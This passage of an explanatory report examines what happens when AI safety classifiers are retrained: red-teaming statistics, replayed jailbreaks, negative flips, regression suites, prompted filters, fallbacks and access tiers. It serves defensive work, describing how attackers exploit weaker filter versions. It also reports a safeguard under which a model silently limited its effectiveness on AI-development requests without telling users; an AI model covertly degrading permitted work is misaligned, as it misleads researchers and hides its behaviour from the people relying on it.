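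Some cues are legitimate. A question about a blood test will usually contain the word "blood", and it doesn't need rewriting for that reason. Antunes and colleagues therefore allow certain features for certain labels, but check that the rest of the text still determines the label among examples that share the feature. For the poisons filter, this means including forbidden questions about blood tests, so that the word "blood" alone doesn't determine the label.

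Antunes and colleagues also give each version of the labelling rules a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits a single character. A developer who stores this code with every example can later find all the examples labelled under an old version. For a constitutional classifier, it would also help to record which model wrote each example, because two models may interpret the same sentence in the rules differently.

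These checks are part of a design for office decisions, not safety filters, and the paper doesn't measure how much each one helps. A language model helped draft the material for the paper's synthetic data, and no expert had reviewed that material before the first tests. The checks are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

The last check is to test the retrained classifier on real requests. In an early trial on 9,092 real legal documents, the model built by Antunes and colleagues agreed with an existing classifier on 91.2% of them, compared with 90.2% for a simple method based on word frequencies. The difference was much larger on the rarer types of document, where the average F1 was 0.75 for their model and 0.37 for the simple method. Questions covered by a revised rule may be just as rare in a filter's traffic, so the developer has to collect enough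 of them and score them separately.

If the classifier does well on the synthetic pairs but badly on real questions, the synthetic ones probably don't resemble what people send. If it fails on the synthetic pairs too, the developer should check the labels and the training before rewriting the rule again.

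## What is lost when a classifier is retrained?

Suppose the retrained poisons filter passes its tests, letting parents ask about lead readings while still blocking would-be poisoners. It is still a new classifier with new weights, and part of the old one's history doesn't carry over to it. Testers had attacked the old classifier for months, engineers had repaired it, and customers had built products around it.

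### Evidence from red teaming

A red-teaming result applies to the classifier that the testers attacked. It may not hold after retraining, because a prompt that used to score just above the threshold may now score just below it. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers by replaying a random tenth of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype, and they acknowledge that the result may not be fully representative.

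Replaying old attacks takes little effort and can reveal that an old weakness has returned, but a stored set contains fewer real tests than its size suggests. Even a helpful-only model with no safeguards gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of the sampled prompts, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filter. A set of 1,000 such prompts would therefore contain only about 160 that a filter has to stop.

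A fresh claim of robustness takes a lot of new testing. If a classifier misses a share p of attacks, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. It takes 30,000 failed attempts to bring that limit down to 0.01%.

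However, a determined attacker's attempts aren't independent. Suppose testers send 10,000 prompts, made up of 200 variations on each of 50 ideas, and none gets through. Counting each prompt as a separate test puts an upper limit of 0.03% on the miss rate. If the variations on an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively run about 50 tests, and the limit is 6%. An attacker who finds a weakness will also use it repeatedly, so a classifier can have a serious weakness even if its miss rate per attempt is tiny.

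The counts Cunningham and colleagues published for four systems show how uncertain such results are. The 95% ranges in the table come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. Real attacks are not independent, so the true ranges are probably wider.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
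| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but its range includes the older design's 0.019. Overlapping ranges alone don't show whether two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities across the two systems, and 22% of their attempts were on the final system. If both systems were equally robust, testers would find one or none of the 14 in the final system about 15% of the time. The final system is probably more robust, but these counts aren't enough to establish that.

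A developer who retrains the classifier has to test it again from the start. To show with 95% confidence that the new classifier's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is below 0.019 per thousand attempts, testers would have to make about 160,000 attempts without finding one. At the pace of the last campaign, that would take about 1,400 hours. If they found one vulnerability, they would need about 254,000 attempts in total.

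The campaigns also differed from each other. Before testing the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics. They also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. Changing the questions can affect the results a great deal because some are much harder than others. In the 2025 programme, four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than thirty succeeded on the easiest. A developer comparing a revised classifier with the old one should keep the payment rules and some of the questions the same, and ideally have the same people attack both.

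The results also depend on who does the testing. No attack from the bounty programme against the two-stage cascade got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The vulnerability rate in the table doesn't include their work.

Evidence about the old classifier still has some value after retraining. If the developer changes one rule, keeps most of the data and trains the same kind of model, the new classifier will probably resist attacks about as well as the old one. In that case, it seems reasonable to replay the stored attacks on all topics and concentrate new red teaming on the changed rule and those closely related to it. If the developer rewrites all the rules and changes the underlying model, the old results are much weaker evidence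 about the new classifier.

### Correct decisions that turn into mistakes

A classifier can improve on average and still get worse on particular cases. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In an invented example, a developer runs an old and a new filter on the same 10,000 conversations:

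| | New filter right | New filter wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter right | 9,620 | 80 | 9,700 |
| Old filter wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, but the new filter makes 80 mistakes that the old one didn't, so the negative flip rate is 0.8%. Those 80 mistakes are 40% of the new filter's errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls this share the negative flip impact. It introduces the measure because a model with few errors can't have many negative flips, which makes negative flip rates hard to compare between models.

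Accuracy alone doesn't show the number of flips. If a new filter makes 200 errors, the old filter may have made all of the same errors or none of them. The filter in the example lost 80 correct decisions and gained 180, but accuracy shows only the net gain of 100.

The developer of a safety filter should count the flips on forbidden and allowed content separately. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 conversations are forbidden, the old filter caught 90 of them, and 30 of the 80 negative flips are among those 90. The new filter then misses a third of the forbidden conversations that the old one caught, even though the overall flip rate is only 0.8%.

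After a rule changes, the developer has to score both the old and new filters with the updated labels. Otherwise, a lead question that the new filter correctly allows will count as a negative flip, when it is a positive flip (a mistake that the new filter has corrected).

### How common negative flips are

No published figures compare a constitutional classifier before and after a revision, so the best evidence comes from related systems. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of openly available language models. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points in the five main updates. Yet on one set of programming problems, after every update the model failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved. The paper calculates this rate only over cases the old model got right,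 so its figures are higher than they would be under the 2020 definition.

Malware detection is closer than writing a program to deciding whether to block a question, because a detector also sorts material into harmful and harmless while attackers try to get past it. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 3–6% of the malware a detector had caught got past it after an update. This could happen even when the updated detector was better overall.

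Those detectors learned from new data with little or no access to the old, while the developer of a constitutional classifier can normally train on both. The problem can remain even with access to the old data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes developers who fine-tune a general model to build a text classifier, then replace the classifier by fine-tuning the same general model on the old and new data together. A developer would retrain a constitutional classifier from a base model in roughly this way, and according to the paper it leads to a high negative flip rate.

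Training usually minimizes total error without regard to which correct decisions are kept, so a retrained classifier can match the old one's total error but make different mistakes. New categories seem to make this worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) notes that image classifiers are most prone to negative flips when developers add classes. The extra classes narrow the gap between the correct answer's score and the others, so a slight shift of the boundary is enough to change the decision. This explanation may not fully apply to a constitutional classifier, which still has only two answers after someone adds a harmful category. But the developer still has good reason to look for flips in harmless topics close to the new category.

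A new model can also resist attacks better on average but do worse on some inputs. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied seven image classifiers built to withstand attack. They replaced weaker models with stronger ones and attacked each model afresh on the same 2,000 images. On roughly 2% to 6% of the images, the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. Replaying the old model's attacks would probably have missed many of these cases, because the researchers tailored each attack to its target model.

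### Training the new model to keep old decisions

Yan and colleagues proposed a way to reduce negative flips that later researchers have applied to several kinds of model. Positive-congruent training adds a penalty when the new model's scores move away from the old model's, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. For a filter with a single score, the penalty on one example is

penalty = λ × (α + β × c) × ½ × (new score − old score)²

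Here c is 1 if the old model was right about the example and 0 if it was wrong. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, α is the weight on every example, and β is the extra weight on examples the old model got right.

When a rule has changed, this penalty can pull the new filter back towards the old rule. Suppose λ and α are 1, β is 5, and any score above zero means "block". The old poisons filter gives a lead-test question a score of 3, but the question should score about −2 under the new rule. The old filter was wrong by the new labels, so c is 0 and β has no effect. The α part still adds a penalty of ½ × 5² = 12.5 if the new filter gives the question a score of −2. The developer would have to set α to zero for the affected topics and apply the penalty only where the rule is unchanged.

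Results from other fields are mixed. Ghiani and colleagues added the penalty to five methods of updating malware detectors, and it cut negative flips by up to half while detection stayed competitive in most cases. Angioni and colleagues found a serious side effect in their image classifiers. The table shows the average change over ten updates, in percentage points, compared with simply installing the new model.

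| Training method | Ordinary errors | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Cases where an attack newly succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.6 | −1.6 | +15.1 | +11.1 |
| The same, with attacks in the training data | −2.6 | −1.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The first method does best of the three on ordinary tests. But it removed much of the models' resistance to attack, partly because it trained only on ordinary images. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from about 41% to 84%. Retraining a constitutional classifier might do less damage, because its training data already includes text in the style of known attacks. Some damage might remain, since the second method did train on attacks and still reduced resistance.

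The third method, which Angioni and colleagues designed, trains the new model to copy the old model on attacks that the old model withstood and to copy a stronger, already trained model everywhere else. It gives up part of the gain in ordinary accuracy and leaves resistance to attack almost unchanged. None of the three methods has been tested on filters for language models. A developer who uses one should run attack tests before trusting an improvement in the flip rate.

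### Repairs that exist only as examples

A classifier that has been in use for some time contains many small fixes, which the written rules may not include. Sharma and colleagues give the ability to fix weaknesses systematically as one reason for fine-tuning a classifier instead of prompting one.

Suppose testers find that the poisons filter misses forbidden questions in one unusual format. The rule was clear and the filter failed to apply it, so the team adds 400 examples in that format and retrains without changing the constitution. A year later, another team regenerates all the data from the constitution. Nothing in the constitution prompts the helpful-only model to write in the unusual format, so the new data has no examples like those 400 and the weakness returns. If the general tests don't include the format either, the team won't notice.

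The 2025 system's ban on coded communication could disappear in the same way. Neither list includes the ban, so a developer who regenerated all the training data from the two lists would leave out the examples that taught the input classifier to block coded communication.

Attackers are likely to remember a weakness longer than the team does. Ghiani and colleagues point out that a fairly small number of Android malware families stay dominant for years, and that criminals reuse or slightly modify old samples instead of replacing them. Jailbreaks are even easier to keep because they are text, and someone can try a collection of old ones on the day a new classifier appears.

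A repair is safer if it is part of the process that generates the data. In the poisons example, the team could add the unusual format to its augmentation program, so that every future dataset contains forbidden and allowed questions in that format. This also covers topics that the original 400 examples didn't. If a repair reflects a decision about what the filter should block, it belongs in the constitution. Other fixes are in the surrounding software or the fixed prompt, and the team needs to record those too.

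Keeping the repair examples is not always enough. If the team trains on 200,000 examples, 400 repairs make up 0.2% of the set. If the next set has two million, they make up only 0.02%, and the classifier may not learn from them as well. The team also has to check the repairs' labels against the new rules, as with any other old data.

### A store of past failures

The best way to keep repairs from being lost in retraining is to permanently store the cases that led to them. Each entry should include the full conversation, the correct label, the rule that justifies it, the classifier version that failed, and the repair. In their later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues set explicit terms for storing and using the data, and required testers to document how they had developed an attack and how long it took. With such notes, a tester can try to adapt an old attack to the new classifier, which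 is a harder test than resending the old prompt.

The team can use the store to build a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it runs on every new version. This is a sensible practice from software engineering. Sharma and colleagues, who build these classifiers, recommend it because a system can become much more vulnerable to one type of jailbreak while appearing better overall. They give no measurements to support this recommendation, and they say they haven't rigorously validated all their advice in controlled experiments.

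In a hypothetical test suite of 20 attack types with 50 cases each, the old filter blocks 950 of the 1,000 cases and the new one blocks 970. But for one type, the number blocked falls from 48 to 30, so an attacker who knows that type has a much better chance than before. The team therefore needs a result for every type as well as the total.

Small groups also produce false alarms. If each of 20 types has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team can expect about one per run. A fall from 48 to 30 is worth investigating, but a fall from 48 to 47 is little evidence of a real change.

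The suite needs cases that the classifier hasn't trained on. For one test set of about 7,000 exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues used only material from testers whose work had never gone into training. This is stricter than dividing the prompts at random, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. A team can test its repairs the same way, by training on examples from one tester and testing on those from another.

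Even a good suite becomes a less reliable test as the team keeps choosing classifiers that do well on it. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on synthetic benchmarks alone for a similar reason, and they recommend regular red teaming by people as well. The store is also dangerous because it contains attacks that once worked and perhaps the answers they produced, so the team has to restrict access to it and can't publish it for other developers.

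### Thresholds, monitoring and customers

Retraining a filter changes the normal figures its operators are used to, and choosing a new threshold by the same method doesn't fully restore them. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated three systems to a target of 0.1% refusals on WildChat, though for the two-stage cascade the target applied to the second stage alone. On Anthropic's live traffic, the three systems then refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries, so the highest rate was about twice the other two.

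Operators may use the number of blocked requests to detect an organised attack. If that number rises by half in the week a classifier is updated, the cause could be the attackers or the new filter. To adjust for the change in filter, operators can run both versions on the same traffic for a while. If the old filter flags 500 requests in a week and the new one flags 350, they can multiply the old weekly figures by 0.7 for a rough comparison. The ratio may differ by topic, so the overall figure could mislead a team that monitors only requests about poisons.

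Retraining can disrupt customers even when the overall refusal rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new filters each block 500 requests per million, but only 350 of those requests are the same. The new filter then blocks 150 requests that used to pass, and most of them may come from one company whose safety data sheets resemble a forbidden topic, even though the company has done nothing differently. Similarly, Ghiani and colleagues point out that antivirus users who see an old threat return may conclude that security has got worse, even if the product now catches more malware.

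The developer can reduce such surprises by asking important customers for typical requests, testing the new classifier on them before release, and announcing the date of the change. A customer whose accepted use depends on one rule could supply a few cases for the regression suite. Software suppliers ordinarily do these things, but their effect on safety filters has not been measured.

### Trying the new version before relying on it

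Shadow deployment is the only remedy here with a published trial on a constitutional classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues ran for a month. They reported a refusal rate, which doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. A developer can learn more by recording both versions' decisions and reading the conversations where the versions disagree.

A reviewer can find every negative flip by reading only the conversations on which the two filters disagree. A filter has only two possible answers, so if the old version was right and the new one is wrong, they must have disagreed. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the reviewer would find all 80 negative flips by reading the 260 disagreements. The reviewer would miss the 120 mistakes that both filters made, but the update didn't cause those.

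A busy service may produce too many disagreements to read them all. Sheng and Lu tested whether any measure of a model's behaviour could identify likely flips. On multiple-choice questions, which resemble a filter's decision more than essays or programs do, the best sign was low confidence from the new model. Among questions the old model had got right, this measure ranked a flip above a non-flip 82–85% of the time on the larger of two tests. Among all questions, without knowing which ones the old model had got right, that fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers are better off reading a random sample of the disagreements, plus every disagreement on the most dangerous topics.

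A shadow deployment provides little evidence of how well a retrained classifier resists attack, because attackers adapt to the filter that blocks them and the shadow version never blocks anyone. They begin adapting to the retrained classifier only when it goes live, so the first weeks after release need closer monitoring than the trial did.

Staged release limits the damage in those weeks. The developer gives the new version to a small share of customers, watches the complaints and blocked requests, and then extends it to the rest. Unlike most software, a safety filter has attackers, and while two versions are live they need to beat only the weaker one. If the service assigns each request to a version at random, an attacker can keep sending the same request until the weaker version handles it. Assigning whole organisations to a version makes this harder, although someone with several accounts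 might still get access to both. Staged release comes from general software practice, and none of the studies described here tests it on a safety classifier.

### Going back to the old version, or using both

If the new filter fails after release, the quickest response is to restore the old one. To do that, the developer must have kept the old classifier's weights, thresholds, fixed prompt, probe and compatible software. The probe is the part most likely to cause trouble, because the old one is useless if the developer has also updated the guarded model. Fully restoring the old system would then mean restoring the old model too.

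Going back to the old filter also restores the old rule. For the poisons filter, this means blocking parents' questions about lead again, which is annoying but safe. If the revision had added a ban on newly recognised dangerous content, going back would allow that content again. A developer who tightens a rule therefore needs a different emergency plan, such as lowering the new filter's threshold and accepting more false positives for a while.

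Another option is to keep using the old version beside the new one. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old language model. Of the three examples they describe in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the others, the old model repaired some negative flips but also replaced correct new answers with wrong ones. An old safety filter would also apply the old rule to any case it received.

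Averaging the old and new filters' scores has the same drawback on the changed topic, and it may not help much on the others. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked well together partly because they made different mistakes. Averaging two separate classifiers of different sizes helped only modestly. An old and a new filter trained on mostly the same data would probably make similar mistakes. Nobody has published a test of combining old and new constitutional classifiers.

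*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* proposes averaging the weights of the old and new models instead of their scores. If one weight is 0.4 in the old model and 0.8 in the new one, an equal average sets it to 0.6. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. Both models must have the same structure, and in practice they should also start from the same base model. The method was designed for cases where the data grows but the task stays the same, so after a rule change the averaged model could follow something between the old rule and the new one.

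A simpler option for topics whose rules haven't changed is to block a request if either filter would block it. Any forbidden request on those topics that the old filter caught is then still blocked. But users face the false positives of both filters. If each wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, with no overlap, the combined rate is 0.1%. The service also has to run both filters and identify each request's topic, and an error in identifying the topic could apply the old rule to the changed topic.

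## Which changes can be made without retraining?

Retraining takes weeks, but a new harm assessment may call for different behaviour the same day. The developer of the poisons filter can respond faster by putting the new rule in a second model's prompt and having that model judge requests. The developer can also move the threshold, change what happens after a block, or give some users looser rules. None of these options changes the trained classifier's weights, so earlier fixes to it stay in place.

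### Putting the rules in a prompt

A prompted classifier receives its rules as text with every conversation. If the developer adds a sentence allowing questions about test results, the classifier can apply it to the next request, and the developer has no old examples to relabel. A badly worded sentence takes effect just as quickly, so the developer still has to test each edit first. The classifier may also fail to apply the edit, as DynaGuard did in nearly two-thirds of Li and colleagues' test cases.

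A company can use more than one kind of classifier. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several that check the same conversation for different harms. Some are prompted Claude models and others are fine-tuned.

Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Haiku classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. One received only instructions (zero-shot prompting), one wrote out its reasoning step by step before giving a verdict, and one had 32 training examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most held-out attacks, added the fewest refusals on Claude.ai and cost the least.

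The difference in cost was large. An average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. The table applies the researchers' method to list prices of the time, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 for Haiku. The result for the fine-tuned classifiers matches the published figure to within rounding.

| Classifiers | Cost per exchange | Added to the cost of the answer |
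|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, zero-shot or with 32 examples | 6.0 cents | 89% |
| Sonnet, step by step | 6.7 cents | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Haiku | 1.6 cents | 24% |

Nearly all of this gap comes from the choice of model. A prompted Haiku would have cost about as much as the fine-tuned one, because both would read the same conversations at the same price. The method also counts the instructions and the 32 examples as free, because it assumes that the service stores them after processing them once.

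The zero-shot classifiers were at a disadvantage too. Like the fine-tuned input classifier, they received a general prompt without the constitution's two lists, but they had no training from which to learn the missing details. The prompt also included an instruction to "err on the side of caution" with unintelligible text, which may have added refusals. A Sonnet classifier with both lists in its prompt might have done better, but the comparison didn't include one.

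In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues added short training examples to the prompt, choosing ones that the zero-shot classifier had judged wrongly, half of them harmful and half harmless. Performance generally improved as they added more, but it still didn't match the smaller fine-tuned classifier, and each example lengthened the prompt. A few dozen examples are still a convenient number for a developer with a new rule, because an expert can check them all in an afternoon.

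### Where the comparison stands now

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about how a current general model would do with the rules in its prompt. Trained classifiers also take much less compute to run now than they did then.

Some evidence favours prompting. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that general models asked whether a question was harmful did much better than specialised filters on the market. Some of those filters caught almost nothing when a harmful question was direct or the attack was new. However, the general models often answered questions they had correctly called harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A model can therefore be more useful as a separate judge than its own refusals suggest.

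That result doesn't necessarily conflict with Sharma and colleagues' comparison. Their classifiers had learned one subject from a large, varied training set, while a filter sold for general use has to cover many subjects. The quality and coverage of the training data probably matter more than whether a developer prompts or trains.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that judge text against a policy. A developer supplies both the policy and the text, and the model reasons about them before giving a verdict. The developer can read this reasoning, which helps show whether a mistake came from an unclear rule.

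The test results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The first column of the table is from an internal test that gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right on all of them. The other columns are F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
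|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The 46% score comes from a strict test, which counts a text as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If each text came with five policies and the mistakes were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single one is unknown.

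The extra training raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, which is some evidence against Li and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning weakens a filter's ability to reason about rules. The increase doesn't show whether the model changes its verdict when someone edits a rule.

OpenAI names two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, so OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. The model can also take a lot of time and computing, which makes it hard to run on everything. The larger version fits on one H100 processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, but it is still much bigger than the smaller HaloGuard model.

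OpenAI also reports that the reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. A filter that reads a policy takes in both the developer's rules and the user's text, so it must follow the rules and resist any instructions in the text. In tests where a user's message conflicted with higher-ranking instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard tended to do worse than the original models. On one test, the smaller version kept to its instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original model. These tests involved chat rather than classification, so they don't prove that such a filter is weak, but they are a reason to test it with attacks before relying on it.

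Other developers have since released filters, including SingGuard and PolicyShiftGuard, that accept a policy as input. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on subjects such as graphic violence and age-restricted goods. These policies are written as prompts, so a developer can adapt one by editing its text.

### How OpenAI uses its internal version

OpenAI developed the method for its own products. It trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI says it can update the policies in live use faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product.

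For biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out conversations on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then checks those against a written rule. This arrangement suits a company that expects to change its rules. The small classifier only detects whether a conversation is about biology, so adding an exemption for lab results means changing only the text given to Safety Reasoner. If a new rule extended beyond biology, however, the company would also have to retrain the small classifier.

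This flexibility takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else. To avoid making users wait, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the model is answering and steps in if it finds something unsafe.

### Self-assessment after the answer

In October 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper method, the self-assessment described by Zhang and colleagues. After answering, Claude receives a hidden instruction to judge the whole conversation. It has already processed the text, so it only has to write a short verdict. This takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs, according to Prothom Alo's Bengali news report *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*.

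Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the harmful conversations that a stronger and more expensive prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't reflect harmful conversations that both miss.

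Self-assessment marks conversations for later review, while the constitutional classifiers block requests or answers in real time. A false-positive rate of 1% would be much too high for a blocking filter, since it is twenty times the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's later classifiers refused. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Reviewers can cope with that by starting with the most serious cases, because each assessment can include a priority and a type of harm.

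The method doesn't depend on a fixed list of rules, so it may detect a kind of harm before anyone has written a rule about it. Prothom Alo reported a test in which the researchers removed certain fraud and cyberattack examples from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats. In August, it found over 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

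Self-assessment mainly helps the developer of a blocking filter limit the damage while preparing a stricter rule. Harmful answers still reach the user, but staff can find the accounts involved. Self-assessment does not help a parent if the old filter has blocked their question about lead.

An ordinary prompted classifier can also search conversations that happened before a rule changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such search, in which Anthropic prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

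### Moving the threshold

A developer can change the classifier's threshold in minutes and at no running cost, but this is the least precise option because the same threshold applies to every topic the classifier covers.

Suppose the old poisons filter scores a parent's question about a child's lead test result at 0.85 and a question about hiding a poisoning at 0.75. The new rule allows the first and forbids the second. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both questions, 0.8 blocks only the parent's, and 0.9 blocks neither. No threshold blocks only the forbidden question, because the filter learned to rank these questions under the old rule. Raising the threshold would also weaken the filter on pesticides, snakebites and every other topic it covers.

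In September 2026, Anthropic began letting people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. The two activities often concern the same piece of code, so a threshold would separate them poorly. Anthropic says this new permission is partly why its cyber safeguards now produce 60% fewer false positives.

Lowering a threshold is more useful in an emergency. If testers find forbidden questions scoring just below it, the developer can block them the same day and accept more false positives until a repair is ready. A developer that runs separate classifiers for separate harms can limit the change to one of them. But a new kind of forbidden content that scores 0.05 would still get through unless the threshold were so low that the filter blocked almost everything.

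Some filters have no threshold to adjust. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for using the model of that name with its software, the model outputs a verdict of violation or safe, with no score. To make such a filter stricter, the developer has to edit the policy.

### Refusing or falling back

The developer can also leave the filter as it is and change what happens after it blocks a request. Instead of refusing, the system can have a weaker model answer. The same requests still trigger the filter, but each mistake does less harm to the user. If the filter wrongly blocks 1,000 questions a week and the weaker model can answer 800 of them well, users get 800 more good answers a week.

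Anthropic has used fallbacks for Fable 5 from the start. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it promised to tell users each time a fallback happened.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the harm assessment for the weaker model. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 because, it says, Opus 5 is less capable in biology and can't help a malicious user as much. If Anthropic later found that Opus 5 could also give serious help with some kind of harmful request, it would have to refuse those requests or send them to a weaker model. It would need to repeat the assessment every time it upgraded the fallback.

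Falling back to a weaker model is a poor substitute for a better rule when people need the stronger one. Either model will probably give a good answer to a parent asking what a lead test result means, but the weaker one may not be good enough for a scientist designing a molecule.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed what one of the model's safeguards did. The launch post had listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) as areas where users would see a fallback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the system card, the technical document published with the model, described another category. When Fable 5 detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models, it would limit its own effectiveness without telling the user.

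AI researchers objected strongly. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's reply of 11 June, in which the company apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in biology. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic planned to make the change that week, but it disabled the model the day after the reply because of the export controls.

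Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It now calls this "the wrong tradeoff".

Hiding the limit gives attackers less to learn from each failed attempt, but a hidden limit does more harm than a visible one when it is wrong. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or a safeguard interfered, and might rely on the answer. Users also can't report a false positive they never see, so the developer loses one of the best sources of corrections.

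Anthropic announced a change in what happens to flagged requests but didn't say it would flag fewer of them. Willison welcomed making the safeguard visible but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. By Anthropic's reasoning, a visible safeguard might need a more robust classifier later, so even this quick change could lead to retraining.

### Looser rules for verified users

Some permissions depend on who is asking, which can't be determined from the text alone. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk cybersecurity work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. It therefore expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

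Access tiers give the system that missing information. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. The company also worked with the US government to develop an access programme for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is a similar arrangement for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model. Participants get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though some content remains blocked.

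Moving a customer into an existing access tier takes no retraining. Creating a tier is slower, because the company has to decide whom to trust, check their claims and give the tier its own rules. A different classifier threshold may be enough to apply those rules, but a detailed set of permissions may need a second trained classifier or a prompted one. A tier also doesn't help ordinary users, such as a parent asking about a lead test result, who shouldn't have to join a research programme to get an answer.

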